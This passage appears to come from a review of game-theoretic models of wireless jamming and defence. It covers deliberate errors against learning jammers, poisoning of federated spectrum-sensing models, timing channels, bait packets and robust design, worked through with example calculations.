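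The payoffs also assume that the radio's choice of whether to defend stays the same while the jammer trains and attacks. At the example's equilibrium, the radio does not defend itself in about two thirds of rounds. A jammer could train in one of those rounds, recognise from its model's low error rate that the data were clean, and keep the model for later rounds, when the radio's deliberate errors would not mislead it. To prevent this, the radio would have to change its behaviour enough between rounds to make old models useless, or defend whenever the jammer might be learning.

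### How much error to choose

In the second version of the game, the radio chooses its level of defence *d*, the share of decisions it reverses, instead of switching a fixed level on or off. The jammer's cost now has a fixed part for sensing and training and a part that grows with how often it jams.

At equilibrium, the radio reverses just enough of its decisions that the throughput an attack removes equals the attack's cost. The jammer attacks with a probability at which reversing slightly more decisions would gain the radio as much under attack as it would lose without one. With both cost factors at 0.1, Sagduyu finds that the radio reverses 33% of its decisions if its objective is throughput and 42% if it is success rate. When the fixed cost of attacking rises, the radio reverses fewer decisions and the jammer attacks less often.

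The two versions can give nearly the same result. Suppose the invented defence in the table reverses 35% of decisions, and that throughput changes in a straight line between no defence and that level. With an attack cost of 0.3, the equilibrium level is then 12%, or 35% of 35%. The radio gets the same average throughput by reversing 12% of its decisions all the time as by reversing 35% of them about a third of the time. The steady version is probably safer, because it gives the jammer no undefended rounds to learn from.

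Sagduyu also lets the two sides find the equilibrium by fictitious play. The radio infers from its own throughput whether it is under attack, and the jammer infers from the acknowledgements whether the radio is defending. In the paper's run, the attack cost is 0.3 and the radio reverses 40% of its decisions when it defends. The frequencies of the two sides' choices always converge to a Nash equilibrium here, because the attack cost depends only on the jammer's own choice, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one, like the detection game.

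### Poisoned contributions to a shared model

A single radio senses the spectrum at only one location, so sensors in many locations could train a better model together. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters and returns the result, and the process repeats. This keeps each client's data private, but it also prevents the server from checking whether a client has trained on false examples.

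Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, study a game in which a defender chooses which clients to admit to federated learning and an attacker chooses which to poison. The clients are sensors at random locations that learn to tell apart two ways of encoding data in a radio wave. The attacker poisons a client by changing the labels on its training examples. The defender's payoff is the accuracy of the shared model minus a penalty for each client admitted. The attacker's payoff is the negative of that accuracy minus a penalty for each client poisoned.

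The paper first calculates the best and worst possible results for any admission policy. If there are *n* clients, *m* of them poisoned, and the server admits *i*, the number of poisoned clients admitted is at least the larger of *m* − (*n* − *i*) and zero, and at most the smaller of *m* and *i*. With ten clients, three poisoned and eight admitted, the server lets in one poisoned client at best and three at worst. If it admitted seven, a perfect policy could exclude all three. The gap between the two bounds shows how much the server could gain by knowing which clients are poisoned.

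In the game with two clients, each client joins with probability *q*, and the attacker poisons each with probability *p*. A client that stays out still receives the shared model, without the cost of contributing, so each has an incentive to let the other do the work. The following accuracies are invented to show how this plays out:

| Clients that join | None poisoned | One poisoned | Both poisoned |
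|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | – |
| One | 0.80 | 0.50 | – |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If the other client stays out, an unpoisoned client raises the accuracy by 0.3 when it joins, and a poisoned one leaves it unchanged. If the other client has joined, an unpoisoned client raises the accuracy by 0.1, or by 0.2 if the other is poisoned. A poisoned client lowers it by 0.1, or leaves it unchanged if the other is poisoned too. If each client is poisoned with probability p, joining adds 0.3(1 − p) on average when the other stays out and 0.1(1 − p) when it has joined. If each client joins with probability q, a client is indifferent between joining and staying out when (1 − p)(0.3 − 0.2q) equals the cost of joining. Poisoning a client affects the accuracy only if that client joins, lowering it by 0.3 if the client is alone and by 0.2 if it is not. The attacker is indifferent between poisoning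 a client and leaving it alone when 0.3q − 0.1q² equals the cost of poisoning.

If both costs are 0.1, each client joins 38% of the time and the attacker poisons each one 55% of the time. The average accuracy is 0.59. Without the attacker, both clients would join and the accuracy would be 0.90.

Sagduyu and colleagues find that clients join less often when costs rise, and that the attacker responds by poisoning more often. In the example, raising both costs from 0.05 to 0.1 has the opposite effect. The probability of joining rises from 18% to 38% and the probability of poisoning falls from 81% to 55%, because each side's probability has to keep the other indifferent between its two choices.

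The two-client results also call for caution. The paper's equilibrium conditions ensure that the attacker cannot gain by changing its poisoning probability for one client alone, but a single attacker controls both probabilities and can change them together. If poisoning the second client adds more harm than poisoning the first, an attacker meeting these conditions would gain by poisoning either both clients or neither. If the second adds less harm, it would gain by always poisoning exactly one. The conditions therefore describe a true equilibrium in which both sides randomize only if the second adds as much harm as the first, as in the example.

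With more than two clients, the defender chooses only how many to admit and the attacker only how many to poison, and chance decides how far the two groups overlap. The probability that *k* of the admitted clients are poisoned is

C(i, k) × C(n − i, m − k) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If the server admits three of five clients and the attacker poisons two, for example, it admits no poisoned clients 10% of the time, one 60% of the time and two 30% of the time.

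Sagduyu and colleagues find that the defender's payoff per client falls as the number of clients grows, because the cost of admitting them rises and the attacker can more easily poison some of them. Higher costs for both sides reduce the attacker's payoff and can eventually raise the defender's, because the attacker becomes less active and this makes up for the defender's extra cost. In this version of the game, the defender never examines the parameters that clients send. A server that compared them and rejected the unusual ones could do better than chance, but the attacker would then have a reason to make its changes harder to notice.

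Both games use simulations of small networks and assume that each side knows the payoffs exactly. The jammer knows how much throughput it would remove at every level of defence, and the attacker knows how accurate the shared model would be with any number of poisoned clients. In practice, both sides would have to learn these figures from actual attacks.

### From simulation to the air

More recent work has tested some of these attacks and defences on real radios, but has not tested deliberate errors against a jammer that learns from acknowledgements. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) describes another way to hide from a jammer's classifier. The jammer attacks one frequency and monitors the others for signs that its victim has moved. The victim secretly moves to a helper's frequency and sends at very low power, while the helper lowers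 its own power by the same amount. In the test, the victim contributed about 1% of the combined energy.

The signals were recorded on three software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs on a computer, placed less than a metre apart indoors. With the false-alarm rate set at 20% or 40%, four kinds of classifier distinguished the altered signals from ordinary ones with 56% to 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar even when the jammer could train on labelled examples of the countermeasure.

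That is good concealment for a single decision, but a jammer that combines many samples might do better. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, an accuracy of 57.5% means the classifier recognises about 35% of altered samples. Over 100 independent samples, the jammer would expect about 35 alarms if the victim had moved and 20 if it had not. It could tell the two cases apart about 95% of the time.

A jammer may also have better information than acknowledgements provide. The jammer in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* used traffic data from the network itself and jammed whenever the reported traffic was above a threshold. In an over-the-air test, it cut the bit rate by 40.5%, almost as much as constant jamming (45.4%). Deliberate errors would probably not mislead it, for the same reason that they fail against a jammer with a power threshold.

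An attacker may also target the classifier that detects jammers. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes an attack on a program that detects interference in a mobile network. The attacker alters the program's inputs without access to its internal workings. The paper evaluates the attack on an LTE and 5G testbed. If such an attack succeeds, the network may not detect the jammer or defend against it.

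In Sagduyu's game, the cost of an attack is simply a number, while in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), part of it comes from being detected. The jammer uses Q-learning to choose a signal type, channel and power level. Stronger jamming does more damage but is easier to detect. Once the receiver detects it, the transmitter hops to another channel, and the jammer has to spend time searching before it can attack again. The defender can therefore raise the cost of attacking by improving its detector instead of making more errors.

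## What do equilibrium results tell a defender to build?

A better detector changes the game by lowering the attacker's payoff. Other equilibrium results show how to play the game as it is. A designer can use an equilibrium to set a parameter, find a change that removes a bad outcome, or calculate a defence's minimum performance against any opponent.

### Setting a number

Most of the equilibria so far give the defender a number, such as how often to hop to the better channel (one time in three) or what share of slots to send in (30%). *Jamming Attacks and Countermeasures in Wireless Personal Area Networks* (Liu, 2012) does the same for a timer. In networks of small sensors, a node that receives no acknowledgement waits for a set time before resending the packet. Liu's jammer sends short bursts at regular intervals and changes the interval when the network changes its timer. Liu models this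 as a Stackelberg game and derives a formula for its single equilibrium, including the network's timer setting. In simulations, this jammer did more damage for its cost than jammers that transmitted constantly, at random or at a fixed interval.

Equilibrium values often depend on facts about the attacker. In the random-access game, for example, the sending rate depends on the jammer's cost, not the transmitter's, so a designer who has measured everything about the network still can't calculate it from those measurements alone.

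### Removing a bad equilibrium

*Fight jamming with jamming* (Chen and Leneutre, 2011) shows how a defender can remove a bad equilibrium. Several backlogged nodes share a channel by random access, and each transmission slightly reduces the sender's utility. The jammer senses the channel and attacks a busy slot with some probability, aiming to keep throughput at or below a threshold with as little energy as possible.

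The game has two equilibria. In one, the nodes send occasionally and the jammer attacks most busy slots. In the other, the jammer is ready to attack every packet, so the nodes send nothing and the jammer shuts down the network without using any energy to transmit.

Chen and Leneutre add an "anti-jammer", a node that sends bait packets that the jammer cannot tell from real ones. If the nodes are silent, a jammer that attacks everything wastes energy on bait. It would do better to stop, and the nodes would then start sending again. Any amount of bait therefore removes the silent equilibrium.

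Bait can also drain the jammer's battery faster at the equilibrium that remains. Chen and Leneutre derive the bait rate that drains it fastest. The table applies their formulas to their example of ten nodes with a cost of 0.01 per packet, and gives energy in jamming packets per slot.

| Throughput the jammer allows | Best bait rate | Jammer's energy without bait | Jammer's energy with bait |
|---|---|---|---|
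| 0.01 | 77% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 0.12 | 9% | 0.430 | 0.433 |

Bait nearly halves the battery life of the most aggressive of these jammers but has almost no effect on the mildest. Throughput stays at the jammer's threshold in every case, so the network benefits only when the battery runs out, as Chen and Leneutre acknowledge.

They also say that the defence does not reduce the network's payoff, but this payoff leaves out the energy used to send bait. If each bait packet reduced the payoff by 0.01, as an ordinary packet does, the network's payoff in the first row would fall from 0.005 to −0.003. The formulas imply that each bait packet draws less than one extra jamming packet. Chen and Leneutre note that a jamming signal of a few bits can ruin a whole packet, so the jammer may use less energy attacking than the network uses on bait. The defence makes most sense when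 the network has much more energy than the jammer, for example if the anti-jammer runs on mains power.

### Information in the gaps

A transmitter can also change the game by sending information in a form that is harder to jam. By the time a reactive jammer detects a packet, the receiver knows when the packet began. The transmitter can therefore encode data in the length of the silence before each packet. This method, called a timing channel, works even if the jammer destroys the contents of every packet.

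D'Oro, Galluccio and colleagues (2014), in *Defeating Jamming With the Power of Silence*, model the contest over such a channel. The jammer cannot erase the timing, but it can delay the next packet by continuing to jam after the current one. The transmitter picks each silence at random between zero and a maximum *x*, and the jammer chooses the average length *y* of its signal. If the clocks are accurate to Δ and the jammer takes a time T to react, the data rate is

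log₂(x/Δ) / (T + y + x/2).

The numerator is the number of bits in each silence, and the denominator is the average time between packets. Longer silences carry more bits but take more time. The jammer's payoff is the negative of the data rate, minus a penalty for the energy it uses.

D'Oro and colleagues set the reaction time to 15 microseconds and the clock accuracy to 1 microsecond. Suppose that each millisecond of average jamming lowers the jammer's payoff by as much as 2,000 delivered bits per second would, which is one of the costs they use. Their formulas then give these results:

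| Order of moves | Average silence | Average jamming signal | Data rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.33 ms | 1.8 ms | 4,330 |
| Transmitter leads | 2.5 ms | Almost none | 4,950 |

When the transmitter leads, it chooses silences so long that extending the jamming signal is no longer worth the energy. The jammer still ruins each packet with a brief burst but then stops. Both sides gain, as they did when the transmitter led in the simplified power game. D'Oro and colleagues prove that the transmitter always gains by leading unless saving energy matters so much to the jammer that it would not extend its signal anyway.

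A few thousand bits per second is enough for a short message but not for video. A jammer that transmits constantly would also hide the start of each packet, but that would take far more energy.

### A guaranteed floor

In the two-channel game, the equilibrium strategy guarantees the transmitter an average of at least 2/3 of a unit per slot, whatever the jammer does. The transmitter can calculate this minimum without knowing the jammer's aims, using only its own channel rates and the fact that the jammer can block one channel at a time.

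The random-access equilibrium has no such guarantee. With a sending cost of 0.2 and a jamming cost of 0.3, the transmitter sends 30% of the time in equilibrium and its payoff is zero. If it sends at that rate and the jammer attacks every slot, its payoff falls to −0.06. Its security strategy is never to send, which guarantees a payoff of zero but delivers no data.

The difference comes from the jammer's energy cost, which keeps it from doing as much harm as it could. The equilibrium strategy relies on that restraint, so it fails against a jammer that does not care about energy.

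Physical limits on the jammer can set a useful lower bound on the transmitter's payoff. If the jammer can attack at most 40% of slots and cannot detect transmissions in time to react, a transmitter that always sends has a payoff of at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per slot.

### Misjudging the attacker

The table shows the transmitter's payoff in the random-access game when it uses the equilibrium strategy for its assumed jamming cost and the jammer responds to that strategy.

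| Jamming cost the transmitter believes in | True cost 0.1 | True cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 0 |

A transmitter that believes jamming costs 0.3 sends 30% of the time. If the true cost is 0.1, each attack stops 0.3 packets on average, which is more than it costs, so the jammer attacks in every slot. Nothing arrives, and the transmitter's payoff is −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06. A transmitter that believes the cost is 0.1 sends 10% of the time. If the true cost is 0.3, jamming isn't worthwhile, so every packet arrives and the payoff is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08.

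Overrating the jammer is therefore the less harmful mistake here. The transmitter sends fewer packets than it could, but those it sends arrive. If it underrates the jammer, it spends resources on packets that never arrive. Overrating even leaves the transmitter better off than it would be at the equilibrium with correct beliefs, because sending less deters the jammer.

Compared with the best the transmitter could do by committing in advance, however, the two mistakes reduce its payoff by about the same amount. If it knew the cost was 0.3, it could send slightly less than 30% of the time and get 0.24, so overrating the attacker loses it 0.16. If it knew the cost was 0.1, it could get 0.08, so underrating the attacker loses it 0.14. Caution avoids a negative payoff, but it may not give the best average.

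Overrating the attacker is also better than underrating it for the radio that makes deliberate errors to mislead a learning jammer, because the radio lost far more when it overestimated the cost of an attack than when it underestimated that cost.

The opposite is true of the timing channel. In the example above, a transmitter that leads and knows the jammer's cost gets 4,950 bits per second. If it overestimates the cost by a factor of 100, it makes its silences too short, the jammer extends its signal, and the rate falls to about 4,140. If it underestimates the cost by the same factor, it waits needlessly long between packets and gets only about 560. D'Oro and colleagues find the same pattern when the transmitter knows only that the cost lies in a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom. Planning for the highest cost gives at least 75% of the payoff with full knowledge, while planning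 for the lowest does very badly.

Bait is also risky when the defender overestimates the jammer. Suppose the jammer in Chen and Leneutre's example allows a throughput of 0.05, but the defender believes it allows only 0.01 and sends bait in 77% of slots. The bait collides with so many real packets that the jammer has less work to do, and its energy use falls to 0.39 per slot, compared with 0.51 without bait. If the defender makes the opposite mistake, it still achieves 84% of the maximum energy drain. Chen and Leneutre likewise advise that too little bait is better than too much.

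The important factor is how the defender's caution affects its own traffic. In random access, caution means not sending some packets that were barely worth sending under attack. In the other two games, it means longer delays or more collisions, which hurt the defender even if the attacker does nothing. A designer can check this by calculating the payoff for each plausible combination of belief and truth, as in the table above.

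### Guarding against a range

Robust design uses a range of possible values instead of a single estimate or a set of probabilities, and chooses the strategy that does best in the worst case within that range. If the transmitter in the random-access game knows only that the jamming cost is between 0.1 and 0.3, it sends slightly less than 10% of the time. No jammer with a cost in that range gains by attacking, so the transmitter's payoff is about 0.08. But if the true cost is 0.05, the jammer attacks every slot and the payoff is −0.02. The defender must therefore still judge where the range ends, though not the exact cost.

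Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS*, apply this idea to a Stackelberg game with an amplifying surface, as in their earlier work. The transmitter leads and knows its own radio channels, but has only estimates of the channels from the jammer to the receiver and to the surface. The true channels may differ from these estimates by up to a fixed amount. The jammer knows everything. The transmitter's payoff is the lowest SINR possible within the error limits, minus a penalty for power.

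Tang and colleagues solve this game in much the same way as the earlier one, but replace the infinitely many possible channel errors with a finite set of conditions that cover all of them. The method finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one.

The simulated transmitter and receiver are about 410 metres apart, and the surface has 20 elements. The transmitter can use up to 5 watts and the jammer up to 10. The uncertainty coefficient is 0.05, but the printed formula defines the limit on the error in terms of the error itself, so it probably contains a misprint. The robust design did better than one that treated the estimates as exact, and worse than one with perfect knowledge. The paper shows these results only as graphs, without percentages.

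The jammer's payoff was also higher against the robust design than against the one that assumed the estimates were accurate. Tang and colleagues explain that a badly matched transmission leads to heavy jamming, which uses a lot of the jammer's power.

The simplified power game shows the same effect. In that game, a leading transmitter uses 2.5 units of power if the jammer's signal reaches the receiver at full strength. Suppose now that the true strength could be anywhere from half to double this estimate. The robust choice is 1.25 units. The table shows the transmitter's payoff:

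| Strength of the jammer's signal | Plan for the estimate | Plan for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 0.457 | 0.375 |
| As estimated | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| Double the estimate | 0.104 | 0.125 |

In the worst case, the robust plan raises the transmitter's payoff by 0.02 and the jammer's from −0.66 to −0.45, because the jammer uses less power. When the estimate is right, the robust plan lowers the transmitter's payoff by about 0.02. The protection is small because the jammer's response changes gradually. The robust plan helps more in games like random access, where a small misjudgement can switch the jammer from inactive to constantly active.

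The design by Tang and colleagues accounts only for errors in channel information. It assumes that the transmitter knows the jammer's cost of power exactly, although this is probably harder to measure than the channels. The design is also more cautious than necessary, because parts of the calculation use the strongest possible jamming channel and others the weakest, and the real channel cannot be both.

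### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the payoffs are guesses. D'Oro and colleagues concede that no universal model describes how jammers and their targets behave in real conflicts, and they offer theirs as a high-level one. Some conclusions depend less on the guesses than others. Any amount of bait removes the silent equilibrium, whatever throughput the jammer allows, but the best bait rate depends heavily on that throughput. The floor in the two-channel game doesn't involve the jammer's payoffs. The optimal sending rate in random access is the weakest kind of result, because it equals the guessed cost.

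A game may also have several equilibria, with no way for the players to know which one to expect. Chen and Leneutre's nodes use energy and deliver nothing if they send at the rate for the active equilibrium while the jammer attacks everything. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where every pairing of the two sides' equilibrium strategies gives the same result. In other games, the defender can change the rules, for example with bait, or commit publicly to a strategy so that the attacker only has to respond.

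Real attackers may not play an equilibrium strategy, either because they make mistakes or because they want something the model leaves out. This does not matter when the defender's strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any attacker. In the random-access game, a reckless jammer loses as much as it destroys, because each attack on a transmitter that sends 30% of the time destroys 0.3 on average and uses up 0.3 of the jammer's resources. That helps against a jammer with a small battery, but not much against one with a generator. If the attacker has predictable habits, a defender may do better by forecasting them, as adversarial risk analysis does, but it then loses the guarantee.

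The hardest assumption to defend in Bayesian games is that both sides share the same probabilities. A defender who uses a range of possible values instead doesn't need to know what the attacker believes. The range can also be measured. Tang and colleagues suggest basing the error limits on how much repeated readings of the interference vary while the surface's settings are known. But a jammer that stays silent or changes its power during the measurements could make the range too narrow or too wide.

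### Tests on real radios

Hardware experiments support some of the assumptions in these games. D'Oro and colleagues cite work by Wilhelm and colleagues, who built a reactive jammer from a software-defined radio, attacked small sensor nodes with it, and found that such a jammer can react quickly and efficiently. D'Oro and colleagues base their numerical example on the same scenario but test the game itself only by calculation and simulation.

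Liu tested an attack on a network of MicaZ sensor nodes. Normal nodes wait for a random time and check that the channel is free before they send. The attacker changed these settings to shorten its wait, so that its bursts reached the channel first. The experiments varied the length and frequency of the bursts, and Liu concluded that the attack used energy efficiently. But Liu tested only the attack on hardware, and used simulation for the game in which the network also adapts its timer.

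Chen and Leneutre tested their defence numerically, and Tang and colleagues tested theirs in simulation. Chen and Leneutre also considered how nodes could apply the strategy without knowing what the others were doing. Each node counts the idle slots between transmissions and uses the counts to estimate how often the channel is busy. Using 10 to 25 counts gave fairly good estimates without slowing the process too much. In their simulation, the nodes and the jammer then settled at the predicted equilibrium.

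The jammer in that simulation followed a fixed rule and accepted 1.87 times its intended throughput, to allow for bait that it couldn't tell from real packets. Without this allowance, it would jam more, use more energy and push real throughput below its threshold. A test with real radios in which both sides could adapt would show whether a jammer makes this allowance.

Such a test could also measure the jammer's cost of attacking. In the random-access game, a network could gradually lower its sending rate until the attacks stopped, and the rate at that point would equal the cost. But a jammer that recognised the test could bluff by attacking for longer.
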